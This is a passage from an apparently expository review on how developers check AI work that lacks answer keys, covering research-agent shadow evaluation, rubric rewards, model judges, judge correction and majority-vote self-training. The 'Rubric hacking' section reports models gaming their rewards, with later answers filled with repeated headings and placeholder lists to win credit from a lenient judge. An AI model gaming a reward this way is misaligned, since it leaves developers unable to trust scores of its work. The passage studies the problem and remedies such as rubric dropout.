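Suppose the company also uses a model to negotiate the purchase, and the negotiation goes well. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. The company can't repeat the same negotiation. It could run a hundred simulated ones and measure how often the model succeeds, but only an expert could judge whether the simulations resemble the real thing.

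Results become easier to validate over time if similar cases accumulate, but someone has to decide which cases are similar enough to compare. This is easy for hotel bookings, because customers want much the same thing, but much harder for company takeovers, which differ in size, industry, law and the personalities involved.

### Agents attempt unpublished research questions

AI research faces most of these obstacles. A new research question has no known answer to check a result against, experts disagree about what deserves publication, and a good review can take days. The importance of a result may become clear only years later.

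One way to test whether an AI system can do research is to submit its papers to a conference. An acceptance is weak evidence if the developer doesn't disclose the rejections. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is more informative because it reports all four attempts. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems to be first authors.

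Kirgis and colleagues developed a more demanding test called shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a tabular model's input data has changed too much for its predictions to be reliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments.

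The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The people supervising them fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6.

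Both agents gave up promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying tables tried a few signals that didn't work, then concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped after spending less than half of their $3,000, though neither had a paper that met its own standard.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews listed serious problems among many minor ones, which may have made it harder for the agents to tell them apart.

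Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training research agents. Their results can't establish that the reviewer they used is reliable. It rejected two bad papers, but so would a reviewer that rejects everything. To calculate its J, they would also need its verdicts on good papers.

The experiment had only five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the papers' weaknesses were severe, and Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same problems when they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

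Shadow evaluation gives unusually well-informed verdicts because someone else has already done the research. A developer couldn't use it to produce the thousands of verdicts needed for training, and it wouldn't work at all for a question that no human has studied.

### A hard benchmark or a broken one

Li and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, studied the narrower research task of making a benchmark. In their AutoBenchmark experiment, an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and grading criteria. Other agents, called solvers, attempted the tasks, and the first agent used their scores to revise the benchmark, producing ten versions in each run. It aimed to lower the solvers' scores, because a benchmark that every model passes is of little use for comparing them.

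A low score could not validate the benchmark on its own, because solvers fail impossible tasks and tasks with wrong grading criteria as well as hard ones. An agent that optimized only for low scores could write tasks that nobody can do. High scores are also ambiguous. In one version of the benchmark, solvers could read files that revealed the answers, and their scores were as close to perfect as they would have been on easy tasks.

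Li and colleagues therefore added model judges to assess whether each version measured what it was meant to and whether its tasks were correct, feasible and useful. The judges also gave an overall verdict. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually produced one that scored 43.5 and passed every check.

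The researchers also varied how much direction a human gave the agent at the start. The most detailed comparison involves Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table gives the solvers' scores out of 100 on the final version.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose a different benchmark) | 90 | 84 | 80 |
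| One sentence, Rebuttal Bench | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources, Rebuttal Bench | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

One sentence of direction made little or no difference to the scores. With only ten tasks per benchmark, even the 5.6-point fall for Muse Spark could easily be chance. The scores without direction come from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, so they aren't scores on Rebuttal Bench.

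Detailed direction had a much larger effect. The agent kept the acceptable version on which Muse Spark scored lowest, so luck may have exaggerated the fall in that model's score. But Nemotron's score fell almost as far, and the agent didn't use Nemotron to choose the version. Claude Opus 5, which the agent also didn't use for its revisions, scored 83.1 on the version made with one sentence of direction and 65.9 on the version made with detailed direction. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the difference for Opus 5 was only about six points. The people giving detailed direction also selected source material for the agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from their instructions and how much from the sources.

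Human advice also helped during one run. The agent was building tasks about bugs that quietly make a trained model worse, and after five versions Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts and grade how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 in that branch and 88.1 in the other.

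There is stronger evidence that human direction made the benchmarks harder than that it made them good. Muse Spark wrote the benchmarks, graded the solvers' answers and judged the benchmarks' quality, so a weakness in that model could have affected all three. An expert would have to work through the tasks to find out whether they are as sound as the model judges rated them. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less direction as they improve, but don't yet know how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult.

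### Whether better models will make tasks easier to check

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was 90% confident that AI would be as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that a reliable path exists, because Anthropic already sees skills from checkable tasks carry over to others.

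The results of general tasks are hard to validate for different reasons. A mission to Mars takes years and may happen only once. A laboratory can test whether a gene-editing method works, but the method's importance becomes clear much later. Readers disagree about novels and will continue to disagree. A way to validate one of these results would not necessarily help with the others.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, argues that people can verify more than they think if they count the parts of each task. For example, engineers can test a spacecraft's engine and software long before launch. These tests reduce the uncertainty, but parts that pass their own tests can still fail together, and someone has to decide whether the mission is worth its cost.

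Another argument is that some tasks look uncheckable only because models do them so poorly. To illustrate this, a researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a way to help human judges. In that experiment, two programs argue about the digit in an image by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements for a correct version each attempt met.

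The number of requirements the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as simply right or wrong. That grading made the ability seem to appear suddenly. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. GPT-4.1 and o3 got them mostly right but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

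In training, GRPO can't learn from eight attempts that all fail a pass-or-fail check. If the attempts are instead scored on 14 requirements and meet three, five or six of them, their scores differ and training can favour the better ones. Attempts by the earliest models would have differed little even when scored against the detailed list, so a developer in 2023 might reasonably have concluded that nobody could write a useful check for this task.

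The example is good evidence that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide steady progress, but it doesn't support much more than that. The experiment was already public, and the researcher could list the requirements because a correct version was known. One person wrote the list and scored the attempts, and later models may have seen other people's code for the experiment in training. The rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study may also hide progress. The papers from their pilot runs, which used Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode, were so much worse that the researchers didn't send them to the experts. A score of 2 out of 6 may therefore represent real progress.

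Better attempts won't remove the other obstacles. A stronger model's business plan still takes years to succeed or fail, and a town that adopts a tax still can't observe the year it would have had without it. Checking may even become harder, since a stronger model's remaining errors can be subtler. The dispute is partly about which tasks people have in mind. Someone patient enough to write down the requirements could always check whether an experiment had been reproduced, but there may be no such list for judging which experiment is worth doing.

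### How far skills carry over from checkable tasks

Developers may not need judgements on hard-to-check tasks at all if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. Published evidence suggests that some skills do carry over, but unevenly.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Because the models had different starting points and training methods, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from fields such as law and medicine. Skills learned in mathematics carried over to code and vice versa, but neither carried over to legal, financial or medical questions.

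Those questions all had answer keys. A model can do well on them and still be unable to give sound legal advice, so the results show how skills transfer between subjects but are only indirect evidence about work that is hard to check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended conversation in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 requests each, varying the requests and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a comparison with a known answer or a reward model. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of conversations in which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

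| Training requests | Source of reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Known answers | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with known answers raised conversation scores by 25.6 points, 45% of the gain from training on conversation. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on conversation also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

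Part of the improvement in conversation may be less impressive than it looks. The starting model could barely hold a conversation, so any training that taught it to finish an answer clearly might have raised its score. The judge was also a model, and it may give high scores to some of the same features as the reward model, which would favour the runs trained on that reward. Yin and colleagues found that the advantage of training on conversation persisted on another benchmark after adjusting for length and formatting, but this doesn't show that people would find the answers more useful or accurate.

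Researchers disagree about how well skills learned from mathematics transfer to other subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) places mathematics among the least transferable of the subjects tested, while *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks it as the most transferable. Both studies measured transfer between subjects with checkable answers, so neither shows whether the skills transfer to tasks like writing essays or business plans.

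These experiments used much smaller models than Anthropic's and far less varied training, so they don't refute Amodei's claim about what his company sees, though he gave Patel no measurements to support it. Kirgis and colleagues studied agents running on a far stronger Anthropic model. The agents were excellent at engineering but poor at judging which results deserved a paper. Incomplete transfer would produce that pattern, but the study didn't compare training methods, so the cause could be something else, such as the model's limited practice with projects that last for days.

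## Rubrics and model judges where no checker exists

Because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over unevenly to open-ended ones, developers also train models directly on open-ended tasks. No program can grade medical advice or a short story, but a person or a model can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and a model judge can grade answers against it. The grades can serve as a reward.

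### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each criterion has a weight, w, and the judge sets c to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

GRPO then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, as it does with a checker's verdicts.

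One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria. The table shows how two invented answers score under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. One gives the low dose and the reason for it but no calculation, while the other calculates carefully but then recommends all 780 mEq.

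| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Low dose, no calculation | Full dose, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | No | Unclear |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
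| Recognises severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | No | Unclear |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.49 | 0.32 to 0.51 |

The full-dose answer only partly meets two of the criteria. A strict judge would give it 0.32 and a lenient one 0.51. With the lenient score, training would favour this answer, which recommends about five times the safe dose.

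An answer can get a perfect score and still be unsafe. Suppose an answer meets all seven criteria but also says that nobody needs to look for the cause of the acidosis once the blood values improve. Its reward is 1, but the cause could be kidney failure or poisoning, which might kill the patient if untreated. An expert could add a criterion about the cause, but couldn't anticipate every dangerous thing an answer might say.

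In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems by counting an answer as right only if it meets every criterion. The full-dose answer would then earn no reward, however good its calculation. Since nobody can list all the criteria, they train a second model, the critic, to name one thing that is probably wrong with each answer. An outside validator checks that point. The critic earns the reward if it is right; otherwise, the model that wrote the answer does.

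Wu and colleagues tested their method on eight-sentence biographies, with a validator that looked up facts in Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Training that checked every fact reached 87% but needed 439,000 checks, while their method needed 77,000. They used the same validator in training and in the test, and the method depends on having one.

Developers can also run basic checks before applying the rubric. In Jin and colleagues' training on web applications, an application in the wrong format or with errors in its code scores 0, and one that fails a check of whether it runs scores 0.1. The judge applies the rubric only to the rest, which score between 0.2 and 1, so an attractive design can't make up for a page that doesn't work.

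### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table gives results for models trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
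| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics and reference answers both helped. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, which is encouraging because a model can write thousands of them cheaply. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than a rubric written for each question.

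In all three rubric runs in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10, without using the weighted formula. This worked better overall than adding up separate marks. The weights may not matter much, since rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% in another test and rubrics with them scored 37.2%.

GPT-4o mini assigned both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well with that particular judge. A better test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. There, the best rubric method beat training on scores the judge gave without a rubric by a relative margin of about 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

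In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) changed the method in two ways. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares answers in pairs on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of the other answers that it beats. Second, training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion makes up half of the reward, and the older ones split the other half equally. They chose the 100-step interval because, when they trained models on only one criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

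They tested the method mainly on short stories, and the human evidence is unusually good for this field. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%.

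The annotators didn't compare the new method with the older one, Rubrics as Rewards, so that comparison relies on model judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories 71.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was less consistent. It preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but scored them slightly lower against a rubric (40.0 compared with 40.8).

The new method improved the starting model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training on a separate rubric for each question. Motwani and colleagues derived their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped.

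### When judges prefer machine writing

Model judges sometimes rank work in nearly the opposite order to experts. In a study of benchmark-making agents, Li and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction, from good computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote replacements of about the same length, and the same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, seeing every pair in both orders. They preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used rubrics generated with GPT-5.6's help, they scored the replacement higher every time.

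Part of the problem was that the rubrics consisted largely of the paper's claims, methods and results, so an introduction that summarised the whole paper scored well. Authors who had deliberately left most of the detail for later sections lost marks.

Li and colleagues assume that the originals are better, which is plausible for papers chosen for their quality, but they don't report a blind comparison in which people read both versions. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports such a comparison for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but a Qwen model judge gave them an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 310, against 2490 for GPT-5.2's. With a gap that large, the judge would almost never choose the human's review. It was more reliable on whether a review covered the expected papers, where its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.55, but it struggled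 to tell good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements.

Correcting a judge for a known preference can make its rankings worse if the preference is partly justified. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes the effect of length from a judge's rankings. It helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. On the Nectar dataset, where longer answers did rank higher, the correction reduced the share of the two best answers correctly identified from 58% to 52%. But GPT-4 produced the Nectar rankings, and it may favour long answers too. A developer would need human verdicts to tell whether length is a sign of quality in a particular task.

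### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

Li and colleagues tried to correct the judges by using published expert writing as the standard, which required no new human labels. One model writes rubrics by following a general instruction, and a judge uses them to score expert passages and a model's replacements for them. A second model reviews the cases where the replacement scored higher and revises the instruction to raise the expert passages' scores relative to the replacements'. In a trial on sections from 13 papers, the average score for expert passages from held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the replacements fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics gave more credit for keeping to the section's purpose and leaving out unnecessary detail.

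They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics. For paper sections, they repeated the process with new rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining weaknesses. GPT-5.6 marked the final results on a scale where the human originals score 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

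The comparison with other models favours the trained model because only it was trained on these rubrics. The rubrics may also reward writing for being human rather than for being good. However, high-quality human papers beat GPT-5.6's writing by 1.39 points and low-quality ones by only 0.37, which suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent.

The rubrics also missed an obvious change in style. In the story task, the model's average sentence length rose from 13 words before training to 27 afterwards, compared with 17 for human authors. When Li and colleagues added a reward from a program that compared such statistics with the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

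The human evidence for the improvement consists of 38 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves without knowing which text was which. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories. These margins are too large to be chance, but the judges had developed the method and knew what it was meant to improve. They also compared the trained model only with its own starting point. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem" (slop is a common name for poor machine writing). The 38 comparisons are good preliminary evidence that the method improved one model, but not that it solved the problem.

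The choice of judge matters as well as the rubric. Even with the fitted rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones. A judge may also favour its own writing over equally good writing by others (self-preference). Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 mark paper sections that Muse Spark had written. On held-out papers, the human originals led by 1.79 points when GPT-5.6 judged and by 1.35 when Muse Spark did. With rubrics based on the original section, the leads were almost equal, at 2.49 and 2.51. The 1.35-point lead could be smaller because of self-preference or because Muse Spark gives less varied marks. Having each model also mark the other's writing would help separate these explanations.

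### Rubric hacking

After the first round of training on paper sections, Li and colleagues' model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human level. On the next set of rubrics, it scored 7.0, below the untrained model's 10.4. The trained model had learned to satisfy the first set at the expense of qualities that the next set rewarded.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed this process during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to use for every training answer.

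Both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In the run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same pattern with reward models.

The later answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Such answers can meet a criterion like "well-organized" on any question with little content. In the later part of the medical run, GPT-4o mini gave credit and Sonnet did not for about 40% of all criteria, while the reverse was rare.

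Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. Sonnet's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, but the empty templates make hacking the more likely explanation. Human marks on a sample of early and late answers would be stronger evidence.

As a remedy, they ignore a random subset of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a good answer scores well whichever criteria remain. The table gives Sonnet's scores with and without 50% dropout.

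| Training | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping early would have helped more, since the science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and averaged 57.4 late in training with it. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't run the stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

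Dropping criteria at random during training works less well when some of them are similar. In the bicarbonate rubric, explaining why the first dose is partial and mentioning the risk of a rapid correction are almost the same requirement. If training drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Treating them as one block raises this to half. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved results further for every model size they tested.

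Motwani and colleagues also tried dropout on their fixed story rubric. With dropout, the rate at which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the starting model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who only wants to know how often a model succeeds has an easier problem, because even a biased judge can help to produce an accurate average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. A more dependable method is to have people audit a random sample and use it to correct the judge's average:

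corrected rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the audited sample

Suppose a model judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People audit 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 30 and wrongly failed 6. The judge's pass rate on the audited outputs was therefore too high by (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 is 68%.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise than the human labels alone. The human verdict minus the judge's is −1 for 30 outputs, +1 for 6 and 0 for the other 164. These differences vary less than the human verdicts do, because the judge is usually right. The standard error is about 2.9 points, including a small contribution from the judge's average over the 10,000 outputs. If the people passed 68% of the audited outputs, their labels alone would give a standard error of 3.3 points. Matching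 the corrected estimate's precision without a judge would take about 258 labels, so using the judge saves 58, or 22%. Expert reviews in GDPval cost $86 on average, so at that rate the saving is about $5,000.

The developer can save more by giving the judge less weight:

corrected rate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula. In this example, if the judge also passes 80% of the audited sample, the best λ is about 0.66, which raises the saving to 32%. With very many judged outputs, the greatest possible saving equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones (here 0.57², or 32%).

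The judge agrees with people on 82% of the sample, but it passes 30 of the 64 bad outputs, an FPR of 47%. Its TPR is 96%, so its J is only 0.49. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends scoring judges by the average of the TPR and the share of bad outputs they fail, which equals (1 + J)/2. This judge would score 74%.

The correction assumes that the audited sample is random and the human verdicts are right. It also needs a new audit for each model, because the judge may score one model's style more favourably than another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) in its estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output, which helps when a judge is more lenient on some questions than on others.

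Correcting the average barely helps training, which depends on individual verdicts. Of the 8,000 outputs the judge passed, about 1,500 are probably bad, but the correction doesn't show which ones. Subtracting 12 points from every reward in a GRPO group would change none of the advantages.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Balanced Accuracy* cites a 2024 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

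To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and a judge each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 90% right. The judge passes the model's answers that match its own and fails the rest. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right. Because they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, so half of the answers the judge fails are correct. The saving then depends on how often the model and the judge make the same mistakes.

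| | No shared mistakes | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 850 | 900 |
| Only the model right | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the judge right | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Greatest possible saving of labels | 44% | 20% | 0% |

If the model and the judge never make the same mistake, every answer the judge passes is right, and only the answers it fails are uncertain. If both are 99% accurate, they disagree on 2% of questions. Half of the failed answers are then right, which gives a variance of 0.25 for each, so the average variance over all questions is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. Without the judge, it would be 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so the judge saves just under half of them. A less accurate judge would save fewer, because more than half of the answers it failed would be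 right.

The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no more accurate model to judge them. Models that learned from similar data are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the real saving may be well below half.

A judge can get around the limit if it has information the model lacks. For instance, a fairly weak judge with a physician's reference answer may mark medical answers more accurately than a strong model can write them. But the evaluation still needs a physician to write a reference answer for every question.

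## Training a model on its own verdicts

A model that judges its own answers has no reference answer or other outside information, so it judges them with the same knowledge it used to write them. Training on these verdicts can still raise its accuracy, though usually not for long, and in some experiments continued training has ruined the model.

### Voting on repeated answers

The model writes several answers to each question, selects some of them, trains on the selection and starts again. It can select answers by grading each one or by treating the most common final answer as correct.

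Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. In five independent tries, the right answer wins the vote if it comes up three, four or five times. The probability of this is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32. Suppose training then makes the model give each answer as often as that answer would have won the vote, and the loop repeats.

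| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Usually wrong | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |

The vote strengthens whichever answer the model already preferred, so accuracy ends up near the share of questions on which that answer was right. If the preferred answer was right on 80 of 100 questions, accuracy would climb from 56% to 80% and stop. If it was right on only 50, accuracy would stay at 50% while the model became almost perfectly consistent.

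Votes work better when there are many possible answers. A right answer that comes up 40% of the time will usually win if the other 60% is scattered over many different mistakes, but it can lose if most of the other tries repeat one misconception.

### The generation-verification gap

The gain from selecting is called the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it formally and made the first systematic measurement of it. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them,

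gap(f, g) = Q(f[g]) − Q(f)

Q(f) is the average quality of f's answers. The model f[g] is f with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight that depends on g's verdict. If the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, only the passed answers remain. In self-training, f and g are the same model.

In the opening example, 40 of the 200 fixes for the booking page worked, including 36 of the 68 that passed the tests. If the model itself had given those verdicts, keeping only the fixes that passed would have raised accuracy from 20% to 53%, a gap of 33 points. With pass-or-fail verdicts on a single request, the gap is positive exactly when the verdicts have a positive J.

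The answers also have to vary, or there is nothing to select, and training has to reproduce the quality of the selected answers. If training falls short by ε, the new model is better than the old one by at least the gap minus ε.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of openly available models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every method of judging, even though they got some questions right. In one exception, a method improved a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters by 3.4 points.

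For larger models, the researchers also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A rise from 60% to 68% uses 8 of the 40 available points, or a fifth. With some methods of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the judging model and shrank with the size of the answering model, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

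Two other tasks, trivia questions and 288 small sudoku puzzles, gave less expected results. The table shows accuracy and gaps for three Qwen-2 models on each task.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

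The trivia result makes sense if a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. The sudoku result is more surprising, because a completed grid should be easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen mathematics being checked in their training data but not sudoku. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

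These were models from 2024 or earlier, and it is still unclear how large a model must be for self-training to work. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, saw almost no benefit in a model with 1 billion parameters, but they cite other work in which models with 1.5 or 3 billion improved. The threshold may depend on the task and the model family.

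When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from putting answers in the required format rather than from better mathematics. The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the models were more likely to find a correct answer within a few tries but less likely to find one within many, apparently because common wrong answers had displaced rare correct ones.

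### How majority voting collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used votes as the reward in reinforcement learning, which updates the model far more often than the rounds above. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers to each maths problem. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the correct answers.

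At first, training on votes and training with correct answers did about equally well on three sets of competition problems not used in training. At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, that peak matched the one reached with correct answers.

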